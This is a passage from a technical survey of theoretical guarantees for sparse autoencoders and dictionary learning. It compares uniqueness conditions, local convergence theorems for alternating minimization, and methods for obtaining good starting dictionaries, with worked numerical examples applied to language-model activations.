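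The hardest condition to meet is having enough variety in the inputs. Song and colleagues' small synthetic test has 16 true features and $k = 3$, which gives 560 possible combinations of three features. Their 50,000 random inputs cover each combination about 89 times, and the random version of the theorem requires four inputs per combination. No real dataset covers all the combinations of a full-sized SAE, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that finite data cannot verify this condition. They treat agreement between SAEs on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

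The third condition, which they call the round trip, replaces the spark condition. If $Dz = Dz'$, the encoder receives the same input in both cases and returns the same code, so $z = z'$. But a standard encoder cannot meet it exactly when $k$ is at least 2 and there are more features than dimensions. Let features $i$ and $j$ be active, and leave out the biases. Before selection, the encoder computes for feature $i$

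$$(w_i \cdot d_i)\,z_i + (w_i \cdot d_j)\,z_j ,$$

where $w_i$ is its encoder vector and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are atoms. This equals $z_i$ for all values of $z_i$ and $z_j$ only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and $w_i \cdot d_j = 0$. If this held for every pair, $W_{\text{enc}}D$ would be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which is impossible because its rank is at most $d$. With an approximate round trip, two codes for the same input can differ by up to twice the round-trip error.

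The training loss measures reconstruction only on the activations that occur. It doesn't measure the round trip on arbitrary codes either, so the 2025 wording was too strong. The theorem also assumes that the SAE has as many features as the true dictionary. Researchers don't know that number for a real network, and Tang and colleagues showed that spare features allow other solutions.

### Tied weights and extreme sparsity

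In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed the SAE's own loss. Their model has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its encoder is always the transpose of its decoder. They show that the true dictionary is the only minimum, up to order, if the SAE has exactly as many units as there are true features, no two true directions have a positive cosine similarity, and true features are so rare that almost every nonempty input contains only one. A feature that occurs alone then activates its own unit, while the other units' responses are zero or negative before ReLU and zero after it.

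The condition on cosine similarities rules out heavy superposition. A $d$-dimensional space can hold at most $2d$ nonzero directions with no positive cosine similarity between any two, or 1,536 when $d = 768$. Cui and colleagues' synthetic data had 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. They found that units responded to fewer true features as the data became sparser. This is useful evidence, but the theorem doesn't cover a network that represents all 200 features.

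The uniqueness theorem also needs a condition on the length of the atoms. Without one, a wrong dictionary can also have zero loss when features occur only alone. For example, if three true directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, the wrong dictionary can contain the same directions reversed and multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. An input equal to one true direction then activates the reversed versions of the other two at 0.71 each, and together they reproduce it exactly. The true dictionary has lower loss on inputs with two active features, but these inputs vanish in the limit that the theorem uses. Holding the atoms at unit length excludes this particular wrong dictionary.

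Cui and colleagues state that, for denser inputs, the true dictionary remains one of the minima if its directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This claim fails when the SAE has a spare unit. With the same three directions, an SAE with the true atoms returns only half of an input that activates two features equally. The earlier four-unit dictionary, with atoms along (±0.71, ±0.71), reproduces every point in the plane, so this wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one.

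An SAE that learns the right dictionary may still return the wrong codes. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the true directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third directions partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly these atoms returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation perfectly but misses the third feature. The spark condition fails here because the second and third atoms lie on the same line. A preference for sparse codes reinforces the error, because the wrong code has two nonzero entries and the true code has three.

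### The same atoms with different codes

Nelson and colleagues define near-identifiability without referring to a true dictionary. An SAE is near-identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data produce dictionaries and codes that match within fixed tolerances, after reordering and sign changes. Researchers can test this on real activations by training twice. However, two runs can agree and both be wrong, and agreement means little if the tolerances are large.

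Their first theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For $k = 2$, its construction gives a dictionary such as

$$(1,\,0),\quad (0,\,1),\quad (0.89,\,0.45),\quad (0.45,\,0.89).$$

The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two encoders can share this dictionary, reconstruct the input perfectly and have no active feature in common. In the general construction, all the atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 40$, such a dictionary could represent only 40 of 768 dimensions. The theorem therefore proves that the problem is possible but does not show how common it is in trained SAEs. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, matched atoms from different TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features active in either run were active in both.

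Their second theorem gives conditions under which dictionaries and codes both nearly agree. It replaces RIP with an approximate form that applies only to sets of atoms that the data bring into play. For any two observed inputs, the atoms active on either one must together satisfy the RIP inequality. The theorem has further requirements:

- for every atom, there are two observed sets of active atoms that have only that atom in common;
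- the codes on each observed set vary in all $k$ directions;
- the reconstruction error is small on every input.

The proof resembles the argument about intersecting planes, with some room for error. Each set of active atoms spans a flat patch, low error forces the patches of the two SAEs to lie close together, and the intersections of patches identify the atoms. For unit-length atoms $d_i$ and their matches $d'_i$ in the other SAE, with signs aligned, the result is

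$$\|d_i - d'_i\| \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between an input and its reconstruction, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both bounds go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

Nelson and colleagues found a gap in their original proof when they formalized it in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof requires the varied inputs that share a set of active atoms in one SAE to also share a set in the other, but their original assumption did not ensure this. They repaired the proof by strengthening the assumption. Lean has checked the main argument, while the step that derives the shared sets from the new assumption has only a conventional written proof.

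Whether trained SAEs satisfy the approximate isometry condition is uncertain. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because their activations can't be negative. If one input uses the first atom of such a pair and another input uses the second, the combined set of atoms is almost linearly dependent and $\delta$ is close to 1. Nelson and colleagues therefore allow negative activations in their SAE variant. They also measure how far dictionaries depart from the condition, but they average over inputs and directions, whereas the theorem depends on the worst case.

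### How reconstruction error weakens the guarantees

Nelson and colleagues' theorem applies only if the error on every input satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)} .$$

For inputs of length 1 and $k = 40$, the error can be at most about 0.7% of the input's length, even with the most favourable values, $\delta = 0$ and $\zeta$ about 1. Their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs scaled to length 1, which corresponds to a typical error of 41% of the input's length, about 60 times the limit.

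When the limit is missed, the theorem no longer rules out an ambiguous dictionary, although the dictionary could still be unique, since a loss can have a unique minimum above zero. In the simple case where an input consists of a single true atom and the SAE reconstructs it with an atom turned by an angle $\varphi$, the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$, so an error of 0.166 allows an angle of 24°. If the atoms of two SAEs deviate by this much in opposite directions, the matched atoms are 48° apart and have a cosine similarity of only 0.67.

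The exact theorems of Hillar and Sommer and of Spielman and colleagues allow no error. Hillar and Sommer expected versions for noisy data to hold, because experiments with noise had succeeded, but left them to future work.

### A unique optimum can remain out of reach

The earlier example with starts A and B meets Hillar and Sommer's conditions for $k = 1$, so only one dictionary reconstructs both inputs exactly with a single active unit. Training finds this dictionary from start B but not from start A. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to solutions that reconstruct the data.

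Classical algorithms can also miss a dictionary that the data determine. Spielman and colleagues' algorithm for square dictionaries was guaranteed to work with about $n^2\log^2 n$ inputs, although about $n\log n$ are enough to determine the dictionary. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, proved that a slightly modified version succeeds with about $n\log n$ inputs, while the original needs at least about $n^{1.99}$ to have even a small chance of success. Between these two sample sizes, the original algorithm almost always fails even though the data determine the dictionary.

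Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization also explains most of the remaining disagreement between their SAEs, though they acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small. Part of their evidence is that a more expressive encoder reduced the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M to 0.148, but agreement between runs got worse. Optimization may well be the cause, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that, because the error is still far above the level at which their theorem applies. At that distance, a lower error does not guarantee closer agreement, even if every run reaches its best possible loss.

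## Convergence theorems that require a start close to the answer

Unlike a uniqueness theorem, a convergence theorem proves where an algorithm ends up from a given starting point. The best-known convergence theorems for practical algorithms assume that the data have the form $x = Dz$ and that the algorithm starts from a dictionary already close to $D$. Closeness is measured by the distance between each starting atom and the corresponding atom of $D$, after matching their order and signs. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so the distance is 0 for a perfect match and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for orthogonal vectors.

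### Alternating minimization

Most of these theorems concern alternating minimization, a family of classical algorithms that split the problem into two easier ones. Each round has three steps:

1. estimate a sparse code for every input, with the current dictionary fixed;
2. update the dictionary, with those codes fixed;
3. rescale every atom to length one.

Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every input is a sum or difference of two of them. The current estimates are (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.9), each about 0.44 from its true atom. The input (1, −1, 0) has inner products of 0.6, −0.6 and 0 with the three estimates. Keeping the two largest in absolute value gives the code (0.6, −0.6, 0). The true code is (1, −1, 0), so the estimated code has the wrong strengths but the right support (the set of active atoms) and signs. The same holds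 for all the other inputs.

The simplest update for the first atom averages all inputs that use it, after flipping those in which its sign is negative. The inputs are then (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and their average is (1, 0, 0). The other atoms cancel because each appears equally often with either sign. One round removes the whole error even though the estimates were poor, because selecting and flipping the inputs requires only the correct supports and signs.

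In real data, samples are finite and atoms overlap, so recovery takes many rounds, and most algorithms use a more refined update. For example, the method of optimal directions (MOD) refits the whole dictionary to the codes by least squares, while other algorithms take a gradient step on the reconstruction error.

### Why a small error shrinks

Let $a_i$ be the current estimate of the true atom $d_i$. Its inner product with an input is

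$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = \langle a_i, d_i\rangle\, z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle a_i, d_j\rangle\, z_j .$$

If $a_i$ is within distance $r$ of $d_i$, the factor in front of $z_i$ is at least $1 - r^2/2$, so an active atom produces a strong response. The sum is cross-talk from the other active atoms. When the entries of $z$ have random signs, most of the cross-talk cancels, and the remainder is typically of order $\sqrt{\mu^2 k + r^2}$, where $\mu$ is the coherence of the true dictionary. A threshold at half the smallest nonzero coefficient then separates active atoms from inactive ones.

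Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved that this rule gives the correct support and signs on almost every input if $r$ is at most of order $1/\log d$. The logarithmic factor leaves a margin because cross-talk is occasionally much larger than its typical size and must stay below the threshold for every atom at once.

Once the supports and signs are right, the expected update has a simple form. For the rule that Arora and colleagues analyse,

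$$a_i^{\text{new}} = a_i - c\,(\lambda_i a_i - d_i + e_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \langle a_i, d_i\rangle ,$$

apart from a negligible term. The number $c$ depends on the step size and on how often and how strongly the atom is active. Since $\lambda_i$ is close to 1, the new estimate is roughly $(1-c)\,a_i + c\,d_i$, a point on the line from the old estimate to the true atom. With $c = 0.4$, an error of 0.10 falls to about 0.06 and then to 0.036. The decline stops when the error is comparable to $e_i$, which comes from pairs of atoms that are active together and has a length of order $k/d$.

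Arora and colleagues describe this as descent on a hidden convex function. If the true codes were known, the reconstruction error would be convex in the dictionary, and gradient descent would find the answer from any starting point. The algorithm doesn't know the true codes, but near the answer its estimates are good enough that its steps point in nearly the same direction as they would with the true codes. Further away, the estimated supports are wrong, inputs go into the wrong averages, and the argument no longer applies.

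### What the theorems require

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analysed a version that finds each code by $\ell_1$ minimization, sets small coefficients to zero and refits the dictionary by least squares. They showed that the true dictionary has a basin of attraction with radius of order $1/k^2$. In their proof, if the atoms are within $r$ of the truth, each coefficient is off by at most $9kr$. The analysis of the update requires this error to be below $1/(288k)$, so $r$ must be below $1/(2592k^2)$. The update then multiplies the dictionary error by at most a constant times $k^3/\sqrt d$, and keeping this factor below one half limits $k$ to order $d^{1/6}$.

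The theorem also assumes that the true dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and that supports are uniformly random. Under these assumptions, the algorithm can reuse the same data in every round and recover the dictionary to any precision.

Arora and colleagues replaced $1/k^2$ with $1/\log d$, which does not shrink as $k$ grows. Their theorem needs incoherent atoms, nonzero coefficients with mean zero and sizes bounded away from zero, and a fresh set of inputs for each round. The starting dictionary must also be close to the true one as a whole, meaning that the largest singular value of their difference is at most twice that of $D$. With finite data, the theorem guarantees convergence only to an error of order $\sqrt{k/d}$. Modifying the update to remove the overlap between the atom being updated and the others makes the remaining error negligible.

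Both theorems assume that all atoms are about equally common, which is unrealistic for language-model features. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2023) drops this assumption. It proves that MOD and a gradient-based relative, ODL, converge from any start within order $1/\log m$ of the true dictionary. The number of fresh inputs needed per round grows with the inverse cube of the rarest atom's frequency, although Ruetz and Schnass expect that a better proof would reduce this.

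Their theorem has an alternative condition that allows much more distant starts. It requires

$$\min_i |\langle a_i, d_i\rangle| \;\gtrsim\; \log m \cdot \max_{i\neq j} |\langle a_i, d_j\rangle| ,$$

together with low coherence and a moderate largest singular value. In words, each estimate must point to its own true atom much more clearly than any estimate points to another's. If that holds, the distance can be close to the maximum of $\sqrt 2$.

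Two other results measure closeness differently. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, require every entry of the starting matrix to be within order $1/k$ of the true entry. They claimed convergence from random starts in the conference version, but withdrew this claim in an erratum and added the closeness assumption. Liang, Fattahi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, allow a constant fraction of all atoms to be active at once. Their simplest theorem, for square dictionaries with orthogonal atoms, limits the combined error of all atoms, so the average atom must start much closer than in the other theorems.

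| Result | Required start | Active atoms per input | Inputs | Error after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | each atom within order $1/k^2$ | up to order $d^{1/6}$ | order $m^2\log m$, reused | at most half |
| Arora and colleagues | each atom within order $1/\log d$ | up to order $1/(\mu\log d)$ | about $mk$ fresh ones per round | falls by a constant factor, down to order $\sqrt{k/d}$ |
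| Ruetz and Schnass | each atom within order $1/\log m$, or a clear one-to-one match | up to order $d/\log m$ for equally common atoms | fresh ones each round, more if some atoms are rare | at most three quarters, down to a chosen accuracy |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | each entry within order $1/k$ | up to order $\sqrt d$ | fresh ones each round, more as the error falls | at most seven eighths |
| Liang and colleagues | all atoms together within order $1/\log d$ | up to a constant fraction | order $d$ | at most half |

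"Of order" omits constants, some of them very large. In Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, the error shrinks by a factor of $25{,}050\,\mu_1 k^3/\sqrt d$, where $\mu_1$ is greater than 1. Even with $k = 1$, this factor is below one half only if the activations have more than 2.5 billion dimensions. The theorem is informative about how the basin changes with $k$ and $d$, but it cannot guarantee convergence for a run on a real network.

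### Autoencoders trained by gradient descent

An autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder can do what the thresholding rule does, because ReLU with a negative bias passes on only inner products above a threshold. The argument about supports therefore carries over, except that an SAE's activations cannot be negative, so random signs no longer make the cross-talk cancel.

*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* proved that such a layer finds the correct support on nearly every input when its weights are close to the true dictionary. The paper's main theorem shows that the expected gradient is negligible throughout a neighbourhood of the true dictionary, provided that the neighbourhood's radius and the coherence are both below order $1/k^2$. This result is weaker than convergence, because a near-zero gradient throughout the neighbourhood does not establish that training moves the weights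 toward the true dictionary. The paper leaves open whether training converges from random weights.

The paper's simulations also show how delicate the choice of bias is. Most used only one or two active atoms per input. With about five active atoms out of 256, the loss was flat around the true dictionary. The suspected reason is that the bias, which the theorem sets in proportion to $k$, kept every unit from activating. If so, even a network initialized at the true dictionary would have only dead features.

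Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved a convergence result for autoencoders with tied weights. An approximate form of gradient descent that rescales the atoms after each step converges at a geometric rate to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary if it starts within order $1/\log d$ of it. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

For ReLU, Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not work with a constant bias. The bias has to be negative enough to suppress the cross-talk caused by errors in the weights, but it also subtracts the same amount from every correct activation, which distorts the update. They therefore shrink the bias by a fixed factor at each step, in line with the shrinking error. Ordinary SAE training adjusts its biases by gradient descent and has no such schedule.

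The conditions are strictest for nonnegative codes, the case closest to an SAE. Because the cross-talk can add up, $k$ must be at most of order $1/r^2$, and the coherence must be at most $r/k$. With $k = 40$, the second condition requires a coherence of at most 0.025 even for $r = 1$. The Welch bound rules this out for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested starting points that their theorem doesn't cover. They generated 10,000 points around ten centres in 784 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with ten ReLU units. One run started from a perturbed copy of the true centres, another from the data's ten leading principal components and a third from random weights. With little noise, the reconstruction loss fell to a low level in all three runs, but the runs that started from principal components and random weights didn't find the true centres. This is a small test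 on very simple data, in which each input uses a single atom.

### How far away a random start is

Take a dictionary of the size used above, with $m = 4096$, $d = 768$ and $k = 40$. The cosine similarity between a random unit vector and any given atom is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d = 0.036$. The largest of $m$ such values is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above zero, so the best match has a cosine similarity of about

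$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8.32}{768}} \approx 0.15 .$$

(Counting negative matches as well replaces $m$ with $2m$, which makes almost no difference.) The corresponding distance is about 1.31. With all constants set to 1, Ruetz and Schnass's theorem requires a distance of at most $1/\ln m = 0.12$, and Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires at most $1/k^2 = 0.0006$. The probability that a random vector lands within 0.12 of any of the 4,096 atoms is less than $10^{-700}$, so trying more random seeds won't help.

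A random start doesn't meet the one-to-one condition either. Among all pairs of a random estimate and a true atom, the largest cosine similarity is about 0.21. Each estimate would need a similarity with its own atom 8.3 times as large, or about 1.7, but cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Ruetz and Schnass also consider a random start unlikely to meet this condition.

At this size, there are obstacles besides the start. Suppose the atoms are random, all nonzero coefficients are 1 or −1, and the method starts from the exact dictionary. The inner product between an input and an inactive atom still has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d} = 0.23$. About 115 of the 4,056 inactive atoms, almost three times the number of active atoms, then exceed the threshold of 0.5, so Arora and colleagues' first step would fail. Ruetz and Schnass's method keeps the $k$ largest responses, as a TopK SAE does, and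 tolerates more active atoms. But with the constants they guarantee, their radius for this example shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.0007, and the coherence would have to be below 0.0002.

### Distant starts that succeed

All of these theorems give sufficient conditions on the start, not necessary ones, so a random start that violates them may still lead to the true dictionary. In practice, algorithms often succeed from much further away than the theorems allow.

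Agarwal and colleagues ran their algorithm on synthetic data with 200 atoms in 100 dimensions and three active atoms per input. A separate procedure supplied the starting dictionary, in which the worst atom was about 34° from its true direction. Alternating minimization reduced the error from 0.56 (the sine of that angle) to $10^{-6}$. The theorem would have required a starting error of at most about 0.00004.

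Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, reports that an algorithm called ITKrM can succeed from even greater distances. ITKrM uses the averaging rule from the example above, but first subtracts the contributions of the other selected atoms. In simulations, it converged to the true dictionary when each starting atom was one part true atom and four parts random noise. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.24 and a distance of 1.23, which is not much closer than a random vector is to its best match in the example with 4,096 atoms.

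No local convergence theorem explains why TopK SAEs with completely random starts recovered all or nearly all of the true features in some of the synthetic tests by Tang and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues.

A larger proven radius doesn't mean an algorithm is better. Before Schnass's paper, the proven radius was of order $1/\sqrt k$ for ITKrM and $1/\sqrt{\log m}$ for the plain averaging rule. The second radius is larger unless $k$ is very small, yet the plain rule performed much worse than ITKrM from random starts.

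### Incoherent starts that lead to a wrong dictionary

The start can matter. Ruetz and Schnass point out that both MOD and ODL can converge to a wrong dictionary from well-behaved starts with low coherence. Schnass's earlier paper gives the construction and describes the wrong dictionaries in detail.

In the simplest one, two estimates are both equal to $d_1$, a third is an equal mixture of $d_2$ and $d_3$, and all others are correct. The dictionary has the right number of atoms, but it contains one atom twice and lacks two others. Schnass sketches a proof that ITKrM stays near this dictionary when the data are noiseless and all atoms are equally common:

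- An input that contains $d_2$ but not $d_3$ has an inner product of about 0.71 with the mixture and much smaller ones with the other unused estimates. The algorithm therefore selects the mixture, and the input pulls it toward $d_2$. Inputs with $d_3$ pull it toward $d_3$ just as often and just as hard, so the mixture stays where it is.
- Both copies of $d_1$ respond strongly to inputs that contain $d_1$ and hardly at all to inputs that contain only $d_2$ or $d_3$. Neither copy is drawn toward the missing atoms.
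- When $d_1$ is active, the two copies often take up two of the $k$ places and push out a correct atom. The resulting errors have random signs and largely cancel in the average.

The mixture is balanced only because $d_2$ and $d_3$ are equally common. If $d_2$ were more common, the mixture would lean toward $d_2$, and the dictionary would come closer to missing only $d_3$.

A dictionary with two identical atoms has a coherence of 1, so a simple check would reveal the problem at the end of training. The starting dictionary can look harmless, however. Schnass starts two estimates at

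$$0.71\,d_1 + 0.71\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.71\,d_1 - 0.71\,v ,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector that mixes many other atoms in equal amounts. These two estimates are orthogonal to each other. If all the atoms are orthogonal and $v$ mixes 100 of them, each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $d_1$ and only 0.07 with each of the others. Inputs that contain $d_1$ therefore tend to select both estimates. Averaging removes $v$ and pulls both onto $d_1$. Since there are only as many estimates as true atoms, at least one true atom is now left without an estimate of its own and ends up sharing one. By repeating this trick, Schnass built a starting dictionary with a coherence of 0.52 from which ITKrM ended with 16 atoms missing.

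The two estimates start only 0.77 from $d_1$, whereas the noisy starts that succeeded were 1.23 from their true atoms. The outcome therefore depends less on distance than on whether each true atom has an estimate that matches it better than the other true atoms. Ruetz and Schnass's theorem requires such a one-to-one match, and they doubt that this condition can be dropped entirely for overcomplete dictionaries. The construction also limits any guarantee based only on distance and good behaviour, because starts like this one exist at distances from roughly 0.7 upward. The proven radius shrinks as the dictionary grows, and what happens between that radius and 0.7 is unknown.

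Random starts lead to the same kind of wrong dictionary. Schnass ran ITKrM from ten random starts on data with 48 atoms in 32 dimensions and two active atoms per input. Four runs recovered 46 atoms and six recovered 44. For each pair of missing atoms, the recovered dictionary contained one duplicated atom and one equal mixture. Every run drew new inputs in each round, so the difference between 44 and 46 may come partly from the data and not only from the starting weights.

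Fewer atoms were lost than random assignment would predict. If every estimate moved to the true atom nearest to it at the start, and these nearest atoms were spread at random, about 36% of the 48 atoms, or 17 or 18, would have no estimate. Only two or four were missing, so most of the initial collisions must have been resolved during training. Spare units should make collisions less harmful. Tang and colleagues' SAEs had 16 units per true feature, and if the nearest features were again spread at random, the chance that no unit starts nearest to a given feature is about one in nine million.

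A single bad atom in the starting dictionary violates the theorems' conditions, so they then guarantee nothing, even for the other atoms. Schnass's runs suggest that a random start usually leads to recovery of all but a few atoms. Ruetz and Schnass expect that a large part of the atoms in a random starting dictionary satisfy the one-to-one condition and converge close to the true atoms, but they leave the proof to future work.

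## Ways to obtain a good start, and guarantees that do without one

The local convergence theorems assume a good starting dictionary, which random vectors almost never provide. Some theorists therefore compute a start from the data with a separate procedure. Others prove that an algorithm works from any start, or from a typical random one, but only under strict limits on the data or the dictionary.

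### Clustering inputs that share an atom

Anyone who could collect the inputs that use a particular atom would find the atom easily, because it is the one direction that they all have in common. Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, showed how to form such collections without knowing the dictionary. Their method relies on the inner product of two inputs, which tends to be large if the inputs share an atom and small if they don't:

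1. Draw a graph with one node per input, and connect two inputs if the absolute value of their inner product exceeds a threshold.
2. Pick a connected pair, the anchors, and collect every input that has a connection to both.
3. Split this collection into pairs, and discard it unless more than 61 in 64 of those pairs are themselves connected.
4. Compute the top singular vector of the sum of $xx^\top$ over the collection, which is the direction that the inputs share most strongly. Add it to the dictionary unless a similar vector is already there.
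5. Repeat with every other connected pair.

Suppose there are 100 orthogonal atoms, every input uses two of them, and the anchors are $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$. Atom 1 can combine with any of the 99 others, and the only combination without it that overlaps with both anchors is atoms 2 and 3, so almost every input in the collection contains $d_1$. Every other atom appears in only a few of these inputs, so the top singular vector lies close to $d_1$. Step 3 guards against anchors that share two atoms. Their collection would contain some inputs with only the first shared atom and some with only the second, and many pairs with one input from each group would have no connection.

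The clustering method needs only about $m(\log m + \log d)$ inputs, but it allows at most on the order of $\min(d^{1/4}, m^{1/4})$ active atoms. It also leaves some error even with unlimited inputs, because the other atoms shift the singular vector slightly away from its target. Alternating minimization can then remove this error. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, the clustering method produced a starting point with an error of 0.56, whereas a random vector would have had an error of about 0.99.

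*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) presents a similar approach that separates the overlapping clusters using tests on three or more inputs. It allows the number of active atoms, $k$, to be nearly $\sqrt d$, but its running time is a power of $d$ whose exponent grows without limit as $k$ approaches $\sqrt d$.

### Reweighting inputs by their correlation with a pair

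The spectral method of Arora and colleagues replaces the graph with a weighted average. It picks two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and computes

$$M_{u,v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \langle x,u\rangle\,\langle x,v\rangle\; xx^\top$$

over $N$ fresh inputs $x$. Take orthogonal atoms again, with $u = d_1 + d_2$ and $v = d_1 + d_3$. An input with code $z$ gets the weight

$$(z_1 + z_2)(z_1 + z_3) = z_1^2 + z_1z_3 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 .$$

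The first term is positive whenever the input contains $d_1$, while the other terms have random signs and average to zero. Inputs without $d_1$ therefore cancel on average, and $d_1$ dominates the matrix with a strength of order $k/m$. Any other atom contributes only when it is active together with atom 1, so its strength is of order $k^2/m^2$. With 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, the ratio between the two is about 100.

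Two checks test whether $u$ and $v$ share exactly one atom. If they share none, the largest singular value is too small, and if they share two, the second largest is too big. If the pair passes both checks, the method adds the top singular vector to its list of atoms, unless the list already contains a similar vector. The method doesn't require the number of atoms in advance, which would be an advantage for real networks.

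Arora and colleagues proved that the resulting dictionary is within order $1/\log d$ of the true one, as their convergence theorem requires. Up to logarithmic factors, the method uses $mk$ inputs and allows $\sqrt d$ active atoms. It assumes that $m$ is at most a constant multiple of $d$.

### Why neither method suits language-model activations

In 2022, Liang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical implementation of these tailored starts, which they considered hard to use on very large datasets. But at moderate sizes, computing time is not the main obstacle. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the spectral method with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and $k = 40$ is about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which is little for modern hardware.

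The bigger problem is that at this size the noise is larger than the signal. Suppose that the atoms are random and all nonzero coefficients are 1 or −1. A shared atom then adds 1 or −1 to the inner product of two inputs. The small overlaps among their other atoms add a random amount with a standard deviation of $k/\sqrt d = 1.4$, so no threshold can separate the pairs that share an atom from those that don't. The clustering proof also requires $k^3$ to be at most $m/1536$. With 4,096 atoms, that allows only one active atom per input, and 40 active atoms would require a dictionary of 98 million atoms.

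The spectral method also fails at this size. Besides the shared atom, $M_{u,v}$ contains terms that point roughly along $u$ and $v$, and here these are more than ten times as strong as the atom. They produce two large singular values of similar size, so the second check would reject nearly every pair.

Both methods also assume that coefficients average to zero and that atoms are about equally common. But SAE activations are never negative, and some language model features are far rarer than others.

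Classical dictionary learning also had little practical need for such procedures. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the usual starting points (random vectors or inputs taken from the data) often work, although they could not explain why.

### A withdrawn claim about random starts

In 2017, Chatterji and Bartlett published a theorem on convergence from random starts at the machine-learning conference NIPS. In an erratum at the start of their corrected 2019 version, they call this claim erroneous. The corrected theorem also assumes that every entry of the starting matrix is within $C/(2k)$ of the true entry, where $C = 1/(2000M^2)$ and $M$, which is greater than 1, is the largest size a coefficient can have. For $k = 40$, the tolerance is below 0.00001, while a typical entry of a unit vector in 768 dimensions is about 0.036.

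The erratum doesn't identify the faulty step, but the theorem's other assumptions show how a start can be close to the true dictionary in every entry and still be uninformative. They limit every entry of the true dictionary to at most $C/k$, so a matrix of zeros is within $C/k$ of the true dictionary and of every reordering of its columns. Such a start doesn't indicate which column should become which atom. Halving the allowed distance removes this ambiguity. The theorem assumes that different atoms differ by at least $3C/(2k)$ in some entry, so no start can be within $C/(2k)$ of two orderings at once. The repaired theorem is local, like the others, and doesn't explain why random starts succeed.

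### Square dictionaries: every start works

When a dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, the starting point need not matter. In *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) use the fact that an atom's true activations are sparser than any mixture of several atoms' activations. They look for a unit vector $q$ whose inner products with the inputs are as sparse as possible, measuring sparsity by the average of a smoothed version of $|\langle q, x\rangle|$.

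Let the atoms be (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally common and never active together, and let $q$ point at an angle $t$. The average is then proportional to $|\cos t| + |\sin t|$. This sum equals 1 when $q$ lies along either atom and rises to 1.41 halfway between them. Descent from any start except the exact diagonal therefore reaches a true atom, and the start affects only which atom the search finds first.

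In higher dimensions, equal mixtures of several atoms can be saddle points. Sun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their objective has no spurious local minima and curves downward in some direction at every saddle. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) gives an algorithm that uses this curvature to leave the saddles and reaches a minimum from any start. After finding one atom's activations, it removes that dimension from the problem and searches again, which also prevents the failure that Schnass constructed for ITKrM, where two estimates settle on the same atom.

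The guarantee from Sun and colleagues holds even when almost a third of the atoms are active at once, provided that the coefficients are random and the number of inputs is large enough (a polynomial in the dimension). They also tried a simpler alternating method on 8-by-8-pixel patches of real photographs. Across 100 random starts per image, the final values of the objective differed by less than 0.1%, which they took as a sign that the method may always reach a global minimum. This is weaker evidence that the 100 dictionaries were the same, because different dictionaries can have equal loss.

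None of this applies directly to an SAE. To isolate one atom, $q$ has to be orthogonal to all the others, and in 768 dimensions no nonzero vector is orthogonal to 4,095 atoms in general position. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of their tools may extend to certain highly structured overcomplete dictionaries.

### Sum of squares: no starting dictionary at all

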